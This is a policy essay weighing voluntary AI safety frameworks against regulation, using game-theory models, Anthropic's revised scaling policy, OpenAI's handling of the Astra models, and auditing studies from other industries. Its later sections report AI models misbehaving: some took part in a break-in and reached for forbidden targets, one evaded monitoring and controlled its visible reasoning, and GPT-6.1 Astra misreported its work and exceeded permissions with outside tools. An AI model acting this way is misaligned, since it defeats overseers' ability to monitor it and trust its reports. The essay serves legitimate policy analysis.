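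People who favour voluntary commitments can add that a regulator would depend on the same tests. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself before release. Hashim and colleagues note that the three leading bills in Washington would all have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up a system of evaluations. But a regulator with the power to block a model still can't detect a danger that no test reveals, so the weaknesses of testing are a poor argument for preferring either a voluntary or a binding system.

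Because test results can be ambiguous, it matters who gets the benefit of the doubt. Under a voluntary framework, the company decides what an ambiguous result means. A delay would cost the company money, but if it released a dangerous model, other people would suffer much of the harm. Under a law that required approval before release, an ambiguous result would keep the model off the market.

With the tests available in 2026, a regulator that insisted on a clean result would have to hold back most new models from the leading companies, including some that might be harmless. Anthropic has already said that it can't make a strong case for low risk from its quick biology tests. The regulator would more likely let a developer argue that its safeguards were good enough even if the model was dangerous without them. It would then need to test the safeguards too. As with tests of the model itself,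 a failed attempt to break through them wouldn't settle the question, because somebody more skilled might succeed.

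## Do commitments survive competition?

Suppose a test clearly shows that a company's new model needs safeguards the company hasn't built yet. Its framework requires it to wait, but a rival with a similar model may carry on and could take the company's customers, staff and lead. Critics of voluntary commitments expect companies to break them under this pressure. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain when the critics are likely to be right.

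### Two games about safeguards

Suppose two companies each decide whether to keep their safeguards or drop them to move faster. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for a company, counting its profits and the danger to itself.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their safeguards | 3 each | 4 each |
| Only one drops them | 4 for the company that drops them, 1 for the other | 3 for the company that drops them, 1 for the other |
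| Both drop them | 2 each | 2 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by dropping its safeguards whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival keeps its safeguards, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival drops them. So both companies drop their safeguards and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both kept them. Exchanging promises doesn't help, because each company still gains by breaking its promise.

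A fine of more than 1 makes keeping the safeguards the better choice in both cases. With a fine of 1.5, a company that drops them gets 2.5 in one case and 0.5 in the other, while keeping them would bring 3 and 1. The fine must be larger if violations can go undetected, so a regulator that catches only half of them needs a fine above 2. California's maximum fine of $1 million is probably too small to deter a large developer.

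The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. Here each company's best outcome is that both keep their safeguards, and the only reason to drop them is fear that the other company will. If *p* is the probability that the rival keeps its safeguards, then

value of keeping them = 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

value of dropping them = 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

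Keeping them is better when *p* is above one half. A believable promise can raise *p* that far without any fine.

Voluntary safety commitments are harder to sustain when more companies compete. Suppose there are five developers, and each is better off keeping its safeguards only if the chance that all four rivals keep theirs is above one half. If the rivals decide independently, each must be at least about 84% likely to keep its safeguards to meet that condition.

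The dispute over voluntary commitments is partly about which game describes the industry. Axios chose the prisoner's dilemma for the headline of *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company is closer to that game if it thinks the danger is small or that other people would suffer most of the harm. But a company whose leaders think a careless race could kill them too has little to gain from winning it, so its payoffs are closer to those of a stag hunt.

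One company of the second sort can lead others to drop their safeguards too. Because it drops its own whatever its rivals do, a rival that would have liked to cooperate gets a payoff of 1 by keeping its safeguards and 2 by dropping them. A law might therefore be necessary even if most developers would prefer to be careful.

According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested in early 2026 that no AI company could slow down alone without regulators. They might say this in either game, since companies in both prefer joint restraint to a race, so their statements don't show which game they are in. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, companies would break an agreement to slow down once they had it.

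Both games assume companies choose only once, whereas real developers release a new model every few months. If dropping safeguards today meant its rival would never cooperate again, a company in the prisoner's dilemma would gain 1 now and lose 1 in every later round. That could be enough to make it keep its safeguards, unless it expected a single launch to decide the race.

### What makes a race more dangerous

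*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a decisive race in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can make up for a lack of skill by giving up some safety. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster that ruins everyone. Adding teams can increase the danger, as can greater enmity, meaning how much a team minds if another one wins.

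With two teams that know each other's skill, the leader's safety level is

*s* = Δ / *e*

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in skill and *e* is the enmity, also between 0 and 1. A lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.2, or an 80% chance of disaster. If the leader were any more careful, the other team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake.

Surprisingly, the danger in the model also rises as teams learn more about their own and their rivals' abilities. For two teams that care only about winning, and whose skill varies over the same range as their safety, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither knows how skilled either team is, but averages about 67% if both know both skill levels. Teams that discover they are close in skill cut their safety to almost nothing, and the extra care taken by teams with a long lead doesn't make up for it.

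OpenAI may soon supply information of this kind. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. OpenAI wants a common measure of progress. In the racing model, publishing it could make a close race worse. Information about safeguards is different, because a company in a stag hunt needs to know whether its rivals are keeping theirs.

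In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) ask how to get out of such races. They think companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other to do so, gain more from joint restraint, and lose more when everyone defects. It also helps if a company loses less by cooperating alone and gains less by taking advantage of another's cooperation. Trust corresponds to *p*, and the other four factors are payoffs in the table, which people can change. For example, raising the value of joint restraint from 3 to anything above 4 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

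Anthropic's chief executive thinks his company has already changed some of these numbers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always take more interest in that practice. If safeguards attract enough good staff, a company no longer gains by dropping them. He accepts that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

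Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting story but thinks the trade-off is poor, because Anthropic draws its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. He also considers Anthropic's own safety standards far too low. Recruiting pressure probably works best for practices that are visible and fairly easy to copy. A company is much less likely to give up several months of work because some candidates preferred a competitor.

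Investors may care less about a delay than companies fear. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose about 7% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). But one day's share price is weak evidence, especially since rumours of a breakthrough at the company had spread the weekend before.

### How Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

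The clearest case of a company reconsidering a promise because of competition is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Since 2023, the company had promised to pause training or delay a release whenever it could build a model but could not meet the safety requirements for it. This commitment gave the rest of the policy its force because it specified what the company would do if it fell short of those requirements.

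Anthropic's commitment had an exception from the start. In GovAI's review of the new version, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund trace how that exception grew. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The second version, of October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to admit how high the overall risk was and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

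Version 3.0 replaced the general promise to pause with narrower promises that depend on what Anthropic's competitors do. These promises mostly concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic provisionally defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
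- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it does.
- If a single competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The first promise resembles the racing model, in which a leader can take more safety precautions when its lead is longer. The second matches how a sensible player behaves in a stag hunt, but it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and if every company demanded that evidence first, they could end up waiting for one another. Neither promise to delay applies when a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is when competition is most dangerous.

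Anthropic's old and new policies can lead to the same result, since both take account of competitors. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if others didn't follow, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do, or if it has a clear lead. If nobody knows what competitors are doing, the new starting point is less safe.

Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards at full strength and promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did. It cut back its future commitments. It turned a commitment to security strong enough to stop hackers working for a state into a recommendation to the industry. It also dropped a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model had reached that threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in detail how it had made the risks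 acceptable.

### The reasons and the reactions

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger to the world depends on what developers do collectively. It wrote that if it paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it made no sense to commit alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

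The argument that Anthropic should compete because a race is already under way holds only if its absence would make the outcome worse. That depends on how much its safety research helps and how much its models speed up other developers. Anthropic is judging its own value to the world, and it has a strong interest in the answer.

Holden Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the original promises, led the work on the new version. It appeared about a year and a half after his Carnegie paper recommended if-then commitments. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky defended the change by arguing that nobody knew enough in advance to choose binding commitments well, and that Anthropic had sometimes chosen badly. He prefers ambitious goals that the company can revise. He also wrote that things might be different with broad political will to slow AI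 down, as there was with nuclear power, but that asking for too much without it could backfire.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change, then came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and rely on the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

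They still had several criticisms. A company that broke a promise to pause would face public anger and perhaps new regulation, while one that admitted to high risk in a report would face much less reaction. Other companies might treat Anthropic's decision as permission to weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return. Anthropic could also have made more promises that didn't depend on its rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. And if the real problem was collective, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

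Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change before it had to break the promise, but he thinks Anthropic still broke a promise because people had relied on it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. One employee, Drake Thomas, agreed that he and others had made the commitments sound much firmer than they were, and called this poor judgement. He also said staff had been discussing something like the new policy since January 2025, more than a year before the public saw it.

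Mowshowitz also thinks the new position goes well beyond the old exception. Anthropic could previously lower its safeguards if another developer had reached a threshold or was about to, but now it may do so even if it is the first to reach the threshold.

The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also objected that Anthropic and its staff used the promises to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. Thomas replied that the promises were meant to make such regulation more likely by showing that it could work. Both may be right, since a promise can provide a model for a law and also make the law seem less urgent.

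### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI had dealt with the same problem ten months earlier by adding a competitor clause, a provision that lets a company lower its own requirements if a rival proceeds without comparable safeguards. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI first has to "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a model at its High or Critical level without such safeguards. It may then lower its own requirements for that type of danger, but only if it

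- judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change,
- stays more protective than the other developer, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 exception in that Anthropic's could apply before a rival had reached a threshold and set no minimum for Anthropic's own safeguards. But Anthropic's exception required the company to campaign for regulation, which OpenAI's does not. Fortune (2025) reported that the OpenAI clause drew criticism when it appeared.

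The requirement to stay more protective limits how far OpenAI can weaken its safeguards, but that limit depends on the least careful developer. If that developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could in principle remove most of its own and still meet the requirement.

The condition about overall risk makes more sense for some dangers than for others. If a rival's model already gives anyone instructions for a known virus, a second model that does the same may add little risk. But if two companies each have a 1% chance of losing control of a model, and the chances are independent, the total risk is about 2%. Each company roughly doubles the total, so neither can fairly call its contribution negligible.

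Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions without the competitor clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are good enough for an ordinary release, it considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI would have to announce that it was using the clause, but making this routine comparison does not itself require an announcement. The clause may not last, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework.

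### Why a company might not declare a threshold crossed

Strict promises can also distort what a company says about its own models. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required very expensive safeguards, or even a pause. This gave Anthropic an incentive not to make that declaration, which the company cited as another reason for the change.

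Competition can weaken a commitment without anyone lying. Suppose the test results are unclear, and staff think a model is about as likely as not to have crossed the threshold. If crossing it would delay the company by six months, managers have a reason to ask for one more test, give extra weight to reassuring results, or decide that the threshold was badly worded. If the delay would be a week, they can simply add the safeguards, as Anthropic did with its ASL-3 protections in 2025.

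The most demanding if-then commitments may therefore produce the least reliable information, even though they apply at the thresholds where accuracy matters most. Anthropic responded by separating the finding from its consequences, so it can now report that a risk is high and go ahead anyway. This removes much of the reason to hide the danger, along with much of what a finding of danger was supposed to achieve. Chris Painter of METR worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

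Companies don't always give in to the incentive to avoid saying that a model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI said that Astra might have reached its Critical level, even though saying so was costly. By then, however, the Hugging Face break-in had made the danger hard to deny. Someone who doesn't bear the cost of a pause could instead decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

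### A broken promise or an unwise one?

Habryka calls Anthropic's old policy unworkable and says the company was right to abandon it, but should still be held to account for breaking its promise. Sam Bowman of Anthropic says the company misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by 2026.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the promise was unwise from the beginning, because a company that keeps its safeguards unconditionally gets the worst outcome, a 1, whenever its rival drops its own. In a stag hunt, the promise could have been valuable, because if a rival believed it, the rival's best choice would be to keep its safeguards too. But the exception for competitors gave the rival a reason not to believe the promise.

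The case is good evidence that reputation alone won't hold a company to a promise it thinks could endanger its place in the industry. Anthropic had staked more of its reputation on safety than any of its rivals, but it withdrew the promise before the situation it feared had come about. The case is not evidence that every voluntary promise fails, since Anthropic kept those that didn't threaten its position. Nor does it show that companies would break a joint agreement, because Anthropic had promised to pause alone.

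Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, describe how a joint agreement might work. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses some of its work, and the other developers are notified and pause related work too. Each resumes only after putting precautions in place and meeting certain safety thresholds. Under such an agreement, a company that pauses would no longer have to fear that its rivals will overtake it in the meantime.

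American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, could be an obstacle to a joint pause. According to Lawfare, the legal risk depends on how much the scheme requires of its members. A company that decides on its own to pause runs little risk because it has made no agreement with anyone. The kind of promise that Anthropic abandoned therefore carries the least legal risk, while a firm joint agreement, which would be easier to rely on, probably carries more. Congress could remove this obstacle by permitting such agreements or by requiring the pauses itself.

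By late 2026, the leading companies were asking for measures that went beyond each company's own commitments. In June, Anthropic said the world should have the option of a pause, and OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must decide the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits for the whole industry in November, with perplexity as a shared measure. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* offered a starting point for shared standards but did not say where the first limit would be or what evidence would allow a company to pass it.

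Amodei's proposals that month give a rough idea of how much competition limits what a company will do voluntarily. He suggested that every developer should have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait on its own.

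## What happened when models reached the thresholds

Supporters say voluntary commitments are enough until models become dangerous. Three decisions test that claim. Anthropic added its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra in August 2026 and then released it, and a few weeks later OpenAI shelved Astra's successor. These cases are not a fair sample, because outsiders would probably never hear about a threshold crossing that a company missed or kept quiet.

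### Anthropic's biological safeguards

Under Anthropic's policy, a new model needed ASL-3 protections unless the company could argue that it was far enough below the lower biological threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer make that argument. It applied the protections without having established that the model was above the threshold. Anthropic later described this as a precautionary approach to doubtful cases.

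This is how an if-then commitment is supposed to work. Anthropic had published its first policy 20 months earlier, which gave it time to build the safeguards, and it used them before it was sure it needed them. But the safeguards were ready and affordable, so it gave up little by being cautious. Nine months later, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause if safeguards were not ready.

Anthropic ran the tests, interpreted the results and judged its own safeguards. It published a report on the safeguards in May 2025, so outsiders could read its reasoning, but nobody outside the company had to approve it.

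### OpenAI's finding about Astra

OpenAI was less prepared. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is at the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls adequate for that level.

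On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and promised to work with government agencies and some AI safety organisations to test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of the framework.

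But OpenAI continued training and tests of Astra that met the new requirements. Whether this broke the company's promise depends on how one reads the rule. The rule applies to a model that has reached the Critical level, and OpenAI had said only that Astra might have. It also stops applying once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and the company could argue that its stricter requirements did this. The framework doesn't define how detailed the specification must be or who has to accept it.

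No outsider clearly had the authority to settle the question, since it is doubtful whether California can enforce the Preparedness Framework.

### Two slowdowns with different causes

For two weeks, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. The company linked the pause to the Hugging Face break-in of July, not to the finding about Astra. Seetharaman, writing for Reuters, also reported that the break-in had prompted the pause.

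OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer. The run was still on hold on 18 August, when OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It also announced that it would extend the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, three weeks after the announcement about Astra, although some smaller experiments remained on hold.

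OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. CEO Sam Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if its models' abilities outpaced progress on safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, which said a few days earlier that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Both may have been right, since their models and safeguards differed, but each company was assessing its own safety.

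### Why OpenAI released Astra

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. In a test of whether it could exploit known flaws, the model had found and used two previously unknown ones. In other tests it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system. The evidence was mixed, because an outside firm, Irregular, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI chose the more worrying interpretation, even though this made the release harder to justify.

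OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the finding and 27 days after first announcing that it might be Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) both give the release date.

OpenAI's justification was that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is the standard in its framework. It had to address the danger that somebody would use Astra for an attack and the danger that Astra would attack something by itself. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempted jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model OpenAI then sold. To test for the second danger, OpenAI recreated the kind of test that had led to the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of the trials, and Astra never did. OpenAI also gave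 only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first.

These are large improvements, but GPT-5.6 Sol is a low standard of comparison because it had just taken part in a break-in. At a refusal rate of 91.5%, the model still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, although OpenAI had other defences behind it. Astra's release bears out AI Lab Watch's objection to the words "sufficiently minimize", because nobody could look up whether 91.5% was enough.

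OpenAI disclosed some weaknesses in Astra. The model sometimes succeeded when the company's testers told it to evade monitoring, and it was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model would be reliable in other settings.

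Irregular and the nonprofit SecureBio both tested Astra before its release, with SecureBio examining its biological abilities. The government also tested it and, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked for no changes. Under the voluntary review scheme, the government could not have required any, and OpenAI made the final decision.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it was less honest than they were about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to press on without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety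 Concerns*, calls this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release because of safety concerns.

The Preparedness Framework probably did not force this decision. OpenAI had already released a model at the Critical level, so reaching that level no longer prevented release. The problem was GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour. Under the framework, a company can cite good behaviour, including few signs of deception, as one of several arguments that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm. But the framework sets no minimum score for behaviour, and OpenAI could have tried to rely on another argument, such as close supervision of the model.

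The decision is therefore better evidence of caution inside OpenAI than of the power of its written rules. It is also hard for outsiders to assess. OpenAI confirmed the news only after the newspaper had reported it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). If OpenAI had released the model, the public might never have known that it had fallen short of an internal standard.

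Shelving a finished model must have hurt OpenAI, but probably less than it would have hurt a company with nothing else to sell. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other GPT-6 models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after the summer's incidents, so another failure would have been unusually embarrassing.

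### Did the frameworks make the difference?

Supporters of voluntary commitments can fairly claim that these cases went better than many critics expected. No American law required OpenAI to announce that Astra might be Critical, yet it did so within a day of reaching that conclusion. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests the delay may be the first public example of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI accepted delays to its research and then gave up a finished product. A regulator might have taken much longer to act.

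Critics can reply that the harm came first, and from a model below the Critical threshold. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High in cybersecurity. OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model that also took part, according to Fortune (2026). The commitments were therefore not enough even before a model reached the level that triggers the strictest rules.

The framework had warned that a model at the High level might get round OpenAI's own restrictions, and it required safeguards against misaligned models before large-scale internal use. OpenAI believes the safeguards it already used for customers would have prevented the break-in. If so, the company knew how to prevent the harm but had not applied those safeguards to its own tests.

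OpenAI also controlled the rules throughout. It had said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, but it dropped that limit in April 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Astra might also have passed the old rule, which took safeguards into account, but OpenAI would have had to argue that the remaining risk was no more than medium. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) said the bigger test would be whether the next framework made the emergency safeguards permanent. OpenAI had apparently not published that framework by early December.

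The break-in explains the two-week pause better than the framework does, but the framework deserves more of the credit for what happened to Astra. Without a Critical level defined in advance, OpenAI would have had no threshold to announce, and staff who wanted more time would have had a weaker case. Still, nobody knows whether OpenAI would have been as careful without the break-in, which had made the danger hard to ignore.

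### How little warning there was

Even a company that follows its framework needs time to prepare safeguards, and a government needs longer to pass a law. Models' hacking abilities have improved so quickly that neither companies nor governments had much time to respond.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures these abilities by having models attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model until 3 September, never beat the institute's hardest network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat it in every run they completed, as the institute reported on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

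The models had some advantages. The institute tested them with their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The institute still thinks the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating. Within a single generation, OpenAI's models went from never beating the test to always beating it. About five months passed between the first success on the easy network and the release of a model that could reliably beat the hard one.

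Outsiders got even less warning, because the institute published its result almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's release. A legislator who waited for that report before proposing a law would have started after customers already had the model.

### How long a law takes

The time from the first proposal to a working law varies greatly.

| Law | First proposed | When it takes effect | Time needed |
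|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | 51 months, then 63 months |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline in November 2026 | Most measures 18 months after enactment | More than 18 months |

California's 12 months understates how long the law took, because legislators had already spent most of 2024 on SB 1047. Counting from that bill's introduction in February 2024, the state needed 23 months to get a law that mainly requires disclosure. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in July 2027, which would be fast, most of it would take effect in January 2029.

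Suppose a law takes *L* months to become enforceable, and the first clear warning comes *W* months before models reach a dangerous threshold. If legislators wait for that warning, then

months without the law after the threshold = *L* − *W*

whenever *L* is larger than *W*. To have the law ready in time, they must start *L* months before the threshold.

OpenAI first treated a released model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. In August, it announced that Astra might be Critical. If legislators had taken the first event as their warning, *W* would have been six months. A law as quick as SB 53 would have arrived six months late. A law that took 18 months would have arrived a year late, and one as slow as the AI Act would have arrived nearly five years late.

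For the 12-month law to be ready by August 2026, legislators would have had to propose it in August 2025, when OpenAI had not yet treated any released model as High in cybersecurity. They would have had to propose the 18-month law in February 2025, before OpenAI published the current version of its framework. Supporters of a slower law have to make their case earlier, with less evidence.

Work on a law has to begin while a sceptic can still truthfully say that no model has crossed the threshold. If lawmakers wait for proof that one has, the law will not be ready in time.

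Weak evidence of a danger can still justify a law. A law that costs *C* and would prevent damage *D* if the danger arrived is worth having when the probability of the danger is greater than *C* / *D*. If the law cost $2 billion and would prevent $100 billion in damage, the probability would have to be above 2%. But *D* is only the damage that this particular law would prevent, so if the law required the wrong safeguards, *D* could be close to zero and no probability would justify the cost.

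### Laws aimed at the wrong danger

Opponents of early legislation can point to several wrong guesses. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, treated persuasion as one of the main dangers, and the company removed it less than two years later. A legislature that had copied the list into law would have made companies test for persuasion while their models were getting better at breaking into networks. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose AI models.

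The harm also occurred in an unexpected setting, since the break-in happened during a company's own tests. GPT-6.1 Astra then failed on honesty and obedience, which no capability threshold measures. A detailed law written in 2023 would probably have missed both problems, and companies might have met its requirements and assumed they had done enough.

But some of the early guesses were good. The 2023 framework also covered cybersecurity, the area in which OpenAI reached a Critical threshold 32 months later. A law covering the same areas could have taken two and a half years to come into force and still have been in time for Astra. Its rules on persuasion would have wasted some money, but leaving out cybersecurity would have been a much worse mistake.

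Legislators can also reduce the cost of a wrong guess by passing an if-then commitment as law, since companies would pay for little more than testing until a model reached the threshold. The slow part, *L*, would then be over before the danger arrives. This works only for dangers that somebody has named, so the law would also need a broader duty or an emergency power for surprises. Emergency powers are fast, as the export controls of June 2026 showed, but officials could also misuse them most easily.

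Europe's experience supports both sides. Its lawmakers first focused on the wrong kind of AI, and added rules for general-purpose models only after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. But because they already had a bill under negotiation, they could change it instead of starting again. The Commission gained the power to enforce those rules on 2 August 2026, five days before OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical.

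## Can auditors and industry bodies stand in for a regulator?

Outside testers can start work within weeks, while a law can take years. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each arranged for independent evaluators to work inside the company. These outside bodies test a company's models or check its safety claims. The six companies that signed the White House accord also promised to hire auditors. How much evaluators and auditors can achieve depends on who chooses and pays them, what they can see, and what happens when they find a problem. Researchers have studied the results of similar arrangements in other industries.

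### Chemical companies and a pledge without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American chemical trade association later created a programme called Responsible Care, which its members had to join from 1989. They promised to follow principles and codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution. At first no outsider checked whether they complied, and the programme had no explicit penalty for companies that didn't.

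King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether membership made a difference. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that American plants must file every year. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

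The industry as a whole became cleaner, but members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more than usual for their sector were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from the programme's good reputation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied a slightly longer period and estimated that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme.

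Neither study was an experiment, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The programme may also have pushed non-members to improve, which a comparison between the two groups would miss. Still, the results are a reason to be wary of pledges that anyone can sign and nobody enforces. Each of six AI companies under heavy public scrutiny will find it harder to hide than one chemical maker among more than a hundred. But King and Lenox could measure pollution only because a law made every plant report it, and no law requires AI companies to report comparable yearly figures on how safely they work.

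### Who pays the auditor in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire an outside auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions could lose a customer.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe a two-year experiment with this system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the regulator to keep 240 plants under the old rules and move 233 to new ones. Under the new rules, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

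Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The worst polluters made most of the cuts.

The researchers changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked all at once, so the experiment can't show how much each change mattered. The regulator's power to close a plant or cut off its electricity and water probably mattered too, because it gave plants a reason to act on an accurate report.

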